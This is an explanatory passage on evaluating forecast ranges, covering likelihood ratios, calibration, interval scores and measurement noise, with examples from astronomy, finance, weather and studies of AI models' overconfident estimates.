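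A theory may still be right even if its central forecast was wrong. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) contrasts two planets that didn't move as Newton's theory predicted. To explain Uranus's orbit, astronomers kept the theory and proposed the pull of an unknown planet, and observers then found Neptune. Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general relativity later predicted the extra turning without any adjustment. Astronomers couldn't have known from the misses alone that a missing planet explained one and a new theory of gravity the other.

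### Why an inside result can be weak support

Measurement A is inside the forecast of 100, but it would also be inside any forecast from 95 to 149 with the same standard deviation of 10. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for 100 in particular.

A wider forecast is even harder to contradict. Suppose another forecaster also predicts 100 but gives a standard deviation of 40, for a 95% range of 22 to 178. A reading as noisy as A would fall outside only if it were below 19 or above 181. A has a z of 0.53 against this forecast and 1.56 against the original, so it seems to agree much better with the wide forecast. But a reading of 70 or 150 would also have been consistent with the wide forecast.

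People sometimes treat a value that is barely inside a range as if the data had confirmed it. Rafi and Greenland reanalyse a study of 2,837 pregnancies in which the mothers had filled antidepressant prescriptions. After one statistical adjustment, the rate of autism among the children was 1.61 times as high as without the prescriptions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.997 to 2.59. Because the interval just included 1, meaning no difference, the researchers reported that there was no association. But on the coin-toss scale, the data are 4.3 tosses' worth of evidence against no difference and only 1.4 tosses' worth against a doubled rate. They fit a doubling better, even though both values are inside the interval. (The association could still come from other differences between the mothers.)

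### Comparing rival forecasts

A better way to measure support is to ask how probable each of several forecasts made the observation. Each forecast implies a normal curve of possible readings, centred on the forecast, with the combined uncertainty as its standard deviation. The height of that curve at the actual reading is the forecast's *likelihood*:

likelihood ∝ exp(−z² / 2) / combined uncertainty

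The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The omitted constant is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when you divide one likelihood by another. Suppose a rival forecast is 120, also with a standard deviation of 10. A's z is 1.56 against the forecast of 100 and 0.14 against the forecast of 120. The combined uncertainty is 14.1 for both, so it cancels too. The likelihood ratio is exp(−0.01) / exp(−1.21), or 0.99 / 0.30, which is 3.3. A is inside both forecast ranges, but it was 3.3 times as probable under the forecast of 120.

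The table compares four forecasts in this way, with the likelihood of the original forecast set to 1.

| Forecast | 95% range | z for A | Likelihood of A | z for B | Likelihood of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, standard deviation 10 | 80 to 120 | 1.56 | 1 | 2.05 | 1 |
| 120, standard deviation 10 | 100 to 140 | 0.14 | 3.3 | 0.41 | 7.5 |
| 100, standard deviation 40 | 22 to 178 | 0.53 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 2.0 |
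| 120, standard deviation 40 | 42 to 198 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 2.4 |

For A, the reading of 122 supports the wide forecast of 100 no more than the narrow one. In proportion to the spread, 122 is much closer to the centre of the wide forecast, which raises that forecast's likelihood by a factor of 2.9. But the wide forecast also spreads its probability over 2.9 times as wide a range of readings, which lowers its likelihood by the same factor. Even a wide forecast centred on 120 is hardly better supported, because it gave so much probability to readings that didn't occur.

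*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a scientific model flexible enough to fit many possible results need not give much probability to the one that occurred. Statisticians call the penalty for this flexibility an Occam factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. *It's all in your head* (2026) explains that the penalty arises automatically from averaging over everything a model allows instead of using only its best fit.

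The method needs a specific alternative to the forecast. *Bayes in the sky* (2008) explains that "Newton's theory is false" is no use as an alternative to Newton's theory, because it doesn't predict what astronomers should see. Likewise, "the forecast of 100 was wrong" doesn't give each possible reading a probability, but "120, with a standard deviation of 10" does.

An alternative forecast fitted after the outcome is still useful, because it shows the most that a reading could count against the original. With the same standard deviation, the best alternative for B is a forecast of 125, whose likelihood is exp(2.05² / 2), or about 8, times that of the forecast of 100. If the centre stays at 100 and only the width can change, the best standard deviation is 24, which gives a ratio of 2.4. B is therefore modest evidence against the forecast, even when the critic chooses the alternative after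 seeing the outcome.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio, so what someone should believe afterward depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought the forecast of 100 was twice as plausible as the forecast of 120 should, after seeing A, think the forecast of 120 is about 1.7 times as plausible as the forecast of 100.

The same calculation can show whether a narrow range that misses the outcome is a better forecast than a wide range that contains it. If the two estimates of UN membership were both 50% ranges on a normal curve, the range of 140 to 150 gave the true figure of 159 about four times as much probability as the range of 50 to 300 did. If they were 95% ranges, the wide one gave it more than 100,000 times as much. The respondents didn't know which level the ranges had. But when Yaniv and Foster asked 43 students for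 95% ranges on questions like this, the ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time, so it is reasonable to treat an unlabelled range as a 50% range. In the experiment where a flood reached 8 km, the 90% range of 2 to 8 km contained the outcome and the 70% range of 5 to 7 km missed it, but the wider range made the outcome only 1.2 times as probable, so it was only a slightly better forecast.

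### The shape of the tails

These ratios depend on errors following a normal curve, and real errors often don't. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity, using the formula for z with the two standard errors. If the error bars were right and the errors normal, about 5% of the pairs would have had a z above 2, and almost none above 5.

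| Pairs of measurements | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 | Threshold that 5% of pairs exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with normal errors | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |

The errors in Bailey's data roughly followed a *Student-t distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. The fewer degrees of freedom it has, the heavier its tails, and Bailey's data typically had between 2 and 4. The heavy tails probably come from mistakes and unnoticed measurement problems, which can be of almost any size. Bailey's figures describe pairs of measurements, and forecasts may behave differently. But if the gaps between forecasts and observations had tails like those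 in medical research, B's z of 2.05 would be unremarkable.

For moderate gaps, the ratios barely depend on the tails. With a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same combined uncertainty, A favours the forecast of 120 over the forecast of 100 by 3.2 to 1 instead of 3.3 to 1, and the ratio for B drops from 7.5 to 5.2. The tails matter far more when the reading is far from both forecasts. If an instrument as noisy as A reads 170, the ratio in favour of 120 is about 400 to 1 with normal errors but only 3.1 to 1 with the heavier tails, because a reading that far from both forecasts probably comes from some large mistake, which could have happened under either.

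According to *Embracing undecidability* (2020), observations of Mercury's orbit favour general relativity over Newton's theory by a factor of 10⁴⁴⁵ with normal errors, but by only 10¹² with a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. The result also depends on which version of Newton's theory is the rival. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) cites a 1992 calculation by Jefferys and Berger that gives odds of only about 30 to 1 against a version with an adjustable extra effect. That effect could have produced 43 arcseconds, but also many other values, so this version is disfavoured for being vague rather than for predicting the wrong number, as the unadjusted theory did.

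Rafi and Greenland go further and advise against claiming that data support a hypothesis at all, since any such claim depends on background assumptions that may be false. For forecasts, it is usually enough to calculate the ratio with both normal and heavier tails. With heavier tails, the ratio for A still favors 120 over 100, but the 400 to 1 ratio for a reading of 170 no longer holds.

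## Judging a record of forecasts

Measurement B is only just outside the forecast of 100. One such miss can't show whether the forecaster's ranges are too narrow, but a record of many forecasts can. *Coverage* is the share of a forecaster's ranges that contained the outcome, and a forecaster is *calibrated* if coverage matches the stated level in the long run. A calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges should miss one time in five, so someone whose 80% ranges never miss is making them too wide.

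A single miss is therefore weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow. It has a 20% chance of happening if the ranges are calibrated and a 40% chance if they contain only 60% of outcomes, so the likelihood ratio is just 2 to 1 in favour of the ranges being too narrow.

### Counting misses

If the forecasts are independent, the chance of exactly k misses in n ranges at the 80% level is the number of ways to choose which k miss, multiplied by 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For four misses in ten, that is 210 × 0.0016 × 0.262, or 8.8%. Adding the chances of five through ten misses gives 12% for four or more.

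| Misses in ten 80% ranges | Chance of at least this many if the forecaster is calibrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 0.6% |

Four misses are twice the expected number but still unremarkable. Five are reasonable grounds for doubt. A perfect record doesn't prove that the ranges are too wide, because a calibrated forecaster has an 11% chance of no misses.

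Ten forecasts are too few to catch most overconfident forecasters. If someone's 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes, they have a 37% chance of missing five or more times in ten forecasts. They have a 90% chance of missing 16 or more times in 50. A calibrated forecaster would reach either threshold about 3% of the time.

### Misses that share a cause

The table assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely, but misses often share a cause. Suppose an economist forecasts next year's inflation in ten neighbouring countries, and the price of oil then doubles. Most of the ten forecasts will be too low, for the same reason.

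A calibrated forecaster who gives ten 80% ranges misses two on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the chance of five or more misses is about 12%, compared with 3% if they are independent, and the chance of no misses is about 24%, compared with 11%. If all ten errors were identical, the ranges would all miss together 20% of the time, and the ten forecasts would provide no more evidence about calibration than one.

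Testers can account for dependence between forecasts by counting groups of related forecasts instead of individual ones. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) tests ranges for how fast storms strengthen or weaken. Because forecasts within one storm are dependent, the researchers set aside whole storms for testing and resampled whole storms to estimate uncertainty.

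### Choosing the miss afterwards

A critic who searches a record for the worst miss will nearly always find something to criticize. For measurement B, a gap at least that large had a 4% chance of happening. But if B was the largest miss among ten independent forecasts, the chance that at least one of the ten would look that bad is about 34%. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% when testing the worst of ten, the threshold for z has to rise from 1.96 to about 2.8. A forecaster who advertises only the best of ten forecasts also ignores the effect of selection, which tends to make the record look better than it is.

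Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes rewards forecasters who exaggerate. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated outcomes from a known normal distribution and compared several forecasters, including one who knew that distribution exactly and one who gave far too much probability to high values. The exaggerating forecaster did worst over all the outcomes, but best when they kept only the highest ones, about 1 in 40.

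Calibrated ranges should also miss more often on cases chosen for their extreme outcomes. In the cyclone study, 90% ranges for wind speed contained about 92% of outcomes overall, but fewer than 90% among storms that had strengthened rapidly. For Hurricane Otis, the ranges missed the largest changes. Such misses matter to people in the storm's path, but they don't show that the ranges were badly calibrated. A fairer test would group cases by something known when the forecast was made, such as sea temperature.

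### How often stated ranges contain the outcome

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected one of the largest records. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked senior finance executives at US companies to forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. The executives gave an expected return and an 80% range, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would fall below the range and a 1-in-10 chance that it would fall above. Of 13,346 ranges, 36.3% contained the actual return. The return was below the range 30.5% of the time and above it 33.2% of the time, when each should have been 10%.

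The ranges were far too narrow. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns since 1950 spanned 42.2 points. If returns follow a normal curve with that historical spread, a correctly centred range 14.5 points wide would contain only 34% of them, so their narrowness alone could explain the hit rate.

These forecasts were not independent, because all the executives in one survey were forecasting the same return, and consecutive surveys covered years that overlapped by nine months. If the 13,346 forecasts were independent, the standard error of the hit rate would be 0.4 percentage points. Allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues estimated it at 7.8 points, about what 38 independent forecasts would give. The gap between 36% and 80% is still more than five standard errors.

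The 2008 crash doesn't explain the low hit rate either. The ranges contained 59% of returns in the calm stretch from mid-2003 to late 2006, and 23% in quarters when options prices implied above-average volatility. Only 5% to 8% of the executives approached usually replied, so the sample may not be typical, but a survey of Japanese chief executives found the same hit rate of 36.3%. In a later analysis of 14,800 forecasts from the US survey, reported by the trade publication Benefits Canada, the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, so a test of the central forecasts alone would have found nothing wrong. But the executives' implied standard deviation was 5.5%, and the actual one was 17.1%.

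People are also overconfident in laboratory studies, where their 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time, according to Soll, Palley and colleagues in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. Professional economists' stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors at short horizons but not beyond a year, according to *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics.

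Early tests of AI models gave results similar to those for people. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small language models to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped, as GPT-4o mini's ranges contained 63% of answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

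*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 larger models 1,000 questions about numbers that would appear in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, and let them search older articles. None of the models' 90% ranges contained the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst at 61.5%. For most models, the ranges contained the answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was over 100,000.

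Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the results, using only papers that came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. For five models, including GPT-6 Astra, the 80% ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported results. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, they contained 65.3%. The ranges were also wider where the errors were larger, as they should be. Because results from the same paper are related, the sample is effectively smaller than 1,459, and a moderately overconfident model could still appear well calibrated.

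These records use different levels, so their hit rates aren't directly comparable. The last column below puts them on one scale, assuming errors are normal and the ranges are centred correctly. A figure of 50% means the ranges were half as wide as they should have been.

| Forecasters | Level | Coverage | Width as a share of the width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, share index | 80% | 36% | 37% |
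| Small AI models, estimation questions | 99% | 65% | 36% |
| Worst of 11 AI models, news questions | 90% | 62% | 53% |
| Best of 11 AI models, news questions | 90% | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1, economics experiments | 80% | 65% | 73% |
| Five newer AI models, economics experiments | 80% | 75% to 83% | 89% to 107% |

GPT-5.1 was also one of the 11 models in the news test. Its coverage there was 74.6%, which implies that its ranges were 69% as wide as needed. That is close to its 73% on economics experiments, so it seems to have been overconfident by a similar amount on two very different tasks.

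Statistical models can be overconfident too. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the 80% ranges from models that combine many decision trees contained 73% to 74% of outcomes, while those from models trained in advance on many other data series contained about 80%.

### Noisy measurements lower the hit rate

A calibrated forecaster can have poor coverage if the outcomes are noisy measurements. In the running example, the 80% range for the true value is 87 to 113. Readings as noisy as A are spread around the forecast with a standard deviation of 14.1, so the range extends only 0.91 standard deviations on either side, instead of the 1.28 needed to contain 80% of the readings, and contains about 64% of them.

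| Measurement's standard error | Readings inside a calibrated 80% range for the true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 2.5 | 79% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 7 (as for B) | 71% |
| 10 (as for A) | 64% |
| 20 | 43% |

Measurement noise also affects the counting test. With readings as noisy as A, a calibrated forecaster gets five or more misses in ten about 28% of the time, compared with 3% when readings are exact. Someone who ignored the noise would wrongly judge many good forecasters overconfident. Noise can't explain the executives' misses, because the return on a share index has practically no measurement error.

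Observation error matters more as weather forecasts improve. In *Inherent Bounds on Forecast Accuracy due to Observation Uncertainty Caused by Temporal Sampling*, Mittermaier and Stephenson (2015) found that at least a quarter of the temperature forecasts the Met Office, the UK's weather service, made six hours ahead for specific sites were within 0.2 °C of the thermometer reading. Thermometers are accurate only to about 0.1 °C, so a difference of 0.2 °C can come largely from the instrument.

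Also, the forecasts were for the temperature on the hour, but UK stations take their readings ten minutes earlier. Mittermaier and Stephenson measured the effect using temperatures recorded every minute at seven sites. Depending on the place and season, a perfect forecast for the hour would appear to be off by an average of 0.16 to 0.44 °C when checked against the earlier reading.

At Heathrow in June 2013, it was 0.22 °C. Part of this was the usual morning warming and evening cooling, which a forecaster can predict and correct for. The other 0.13 °C came from irregular changes, such as passing clouds, which no correction can remove.

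Temperature forecasts for Heathrow missed by 0.6 to 0.8 °C on average in 2014. Suppose the average miss is 0.6 °C, and the difference between the forecast time and the observing time typically changes the temperature by 0.22 °C. A calibrated 80% range for the temperature on the hour would then contain about 77% of the readings, assuming normal errors. If forecasters cut the average miss to 0.3 °C without changing the observing time, the figure would fall to about 62%, so their ranges would look worse because their forecasts had improved.

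The simplest correction is to widen the range to allow for measurement error, as in the difference test, before counting hits. For readings as noisy as A, the 80% range of 87 to 113 becomes 82 to 118. A range based on past misses needs no widening. Weather services often forecast with an *ensemble*, a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions. Mittermaier and Stephenson describe how the weather researcher Bowler adapted this correction to ensembles in 2008 by adding to each run random errors of the size expected in the observations, so that the runs forecast readings instead of true temperatures.

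Since the two variances add, a tester can also subtract the noise from the average squared error:

corrected squared error = average of (gap² − standard error²)

For readings as noisy as A, that leaves 200 − 100 = 100, the forecaster's own variance. Vivalt used this correction for the economics experiments, whose reported results are also estimates. Where standard errors were available, the correction reduced GPT-6 Astra's average squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so sampling noise accounted for nearly 40% of the original figure. The correction only makes sense for an average, because the subtraction can give a negative number for a single forecast.

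Vivalt avoided the problem for coverage by telling the models to include sampling noise in their ranges. If GPT-6 Astra had instead given perfectly calibrated ranges for the true effects, those ranges would have contained only about 68% of the reported results, assuming normal errors of similar size throughout.

### Scoring width and misses together

A forecaster can get perfect coverage without knowing anything. Someone who gives absurdly wide ranges for eight forecasts in ten and absurdly narrow ones for the other two will have 80% coverage at the 80% level. To prevent this, statisticians use the *interval score*, which penalises both width and misses:

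interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range

Here α is the probability left outside the range, so it is 0.05 for a 95% range and 2/α is 40. The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the range, and a lower score is better. Measurement A, at 122, is 2 above the range of 80 to 120, so that forecast scores 40 + 40 × 2 = 120. The vague forecast of 22 to 178 contains A, so its score is its width, 156, which is worse than the narrow forecast's score even though the narrow forecast missed.

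With the multiplier 2/α, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the range they believe. Raising the top of a 95% range by 1 always adds 1 to the penalty for width, and it takes 40 off the penalty for missing whenever the outcome is above the range. If the chance of such an outcome is more than 2.5%, the average reduction is more than 1 and the forecaster should raise the top. If the chance is less than 2.5%, the forecaster should lower it. The best top therefore has exactly 2.5% of the probability above it, and by the same argument the best bottom has 2.5% below it.

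The table shows average scores when the true value is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and someone measures it exactly.

| 95% range given | Actual coverage | Width | Average penalty for misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 68% | 20 | 67 | 87 |
| 80 to 120 | 95% | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| 70 to 130 | 99.7% | 60 | 0.3 | 60 |
| 22 to 178 | 100% | 156 | 0 | 156 |

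The score can also distinguish forecasters whose coverage is nearly the same. In the cyclone study, a model that used both numerical data and human forecasters' written discussions had an interval score of 57.3 for wind speed, against 62.3 for a model that used only the numerical data, when the researchers built both models' ranges the same way. In the news test, GPT-5.4 had slightly higher coverage than GPT-5.1 (75.3% against 74.6%) but a clearly worse score. Qin and Andriushchenko took logarithms before computing the score, because otherwise questions with answers in the millions would far outweigh the rest.

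Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval* *score*, warn that correct overall coverage can hide errors that cancel out. A forecaster who always gives the same width may have ranges that are too wide in easy cases and too narrow in hard ones, and still average 80%. They split the average score into parts:

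average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score from giving the same range every time, with the right width for all the outcomes together. Discrimination is the improvement that the information in the forecaster's ranges makes possible, and miscalibration is what the forecaster loses by placing the ends of those ranges badly. A forecaster with high miscalibration knows something useful but states it badly, which can often be fixed.

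*Conformal prediction* is one way to correct a forecaster's ranges, using their own record. Suppose a forecaster's last nine 80% ranges contained the outcome five times and missed it by 1, 3, 5 and 11 the other four times. To get 80% coverage on the next forecast, the method takes the eighth-smallest of the nine distances (counting outcomes inside the range as negative), which is 5, and moves both ends of the new range out by that much. A range of 87 to 113 becomes 82 to 118. Epstein and colleagues calculated the adjustment from 500 estimation questions and tested it on another 500. The models' 99% ranges then had close to 99% coverage, and their interval score, where lower is better, fell by more than half even though the ranges were wider. The method works only if the new questions resemble the old ones.

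Measurement noise also distorts the interval score. The table gives the scores of the narrow and vague 95% forecasts on both measurements, first as stated and then widened to account for the noise of each reading.

| Range scored | Score for A (122) | Score for B (125) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast as stated, 80 to 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Vague forecast as stated, 22 to 178 | 156 | 156 |
| Narrow forecast widened for noise | 56 | 88 |
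| Vague forecast widened for noise | 162 | 160 |

With the ranges as stated, the narrow forecast scores better than the vague one on A and worse on B, although the readings are only 3 apart. Both ranges are for the true value, so comparing them with readings penalises the narrow forecast for instrument error. Once the ranges are widened to include measurement noise, the narrow forecast scores better on both.

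Even a correctly widened range can win or lose by luck in a single case. When measurement error is negligible, an overconfident forecaster who gives 90 to 110 beats an honest one who gives 80 to 120 about 71% of the time, because most outcomes are close to 100 and the narrower range gets a smaller penalty for its width. But the honest forecaster has the lower average penalty, 47 against 87, because the overconfident one is penalized so heavily for misses.

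The number of forecasts needed to rank forecasters correctly depends on how much the forecasters differ. In one of Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's simulations, one of five forecasters knew the exact distribution that produced the outcomes. After 1,000 forecasts, two common scores, one for central forecasts and one for whole distributions, still ranked that forecaster third. All the scores put the forecasters in the right order only after a million forecasts. They therefore recommend using more than one score and reporting an uncertainty range for each average score that accounts for correlated errors.
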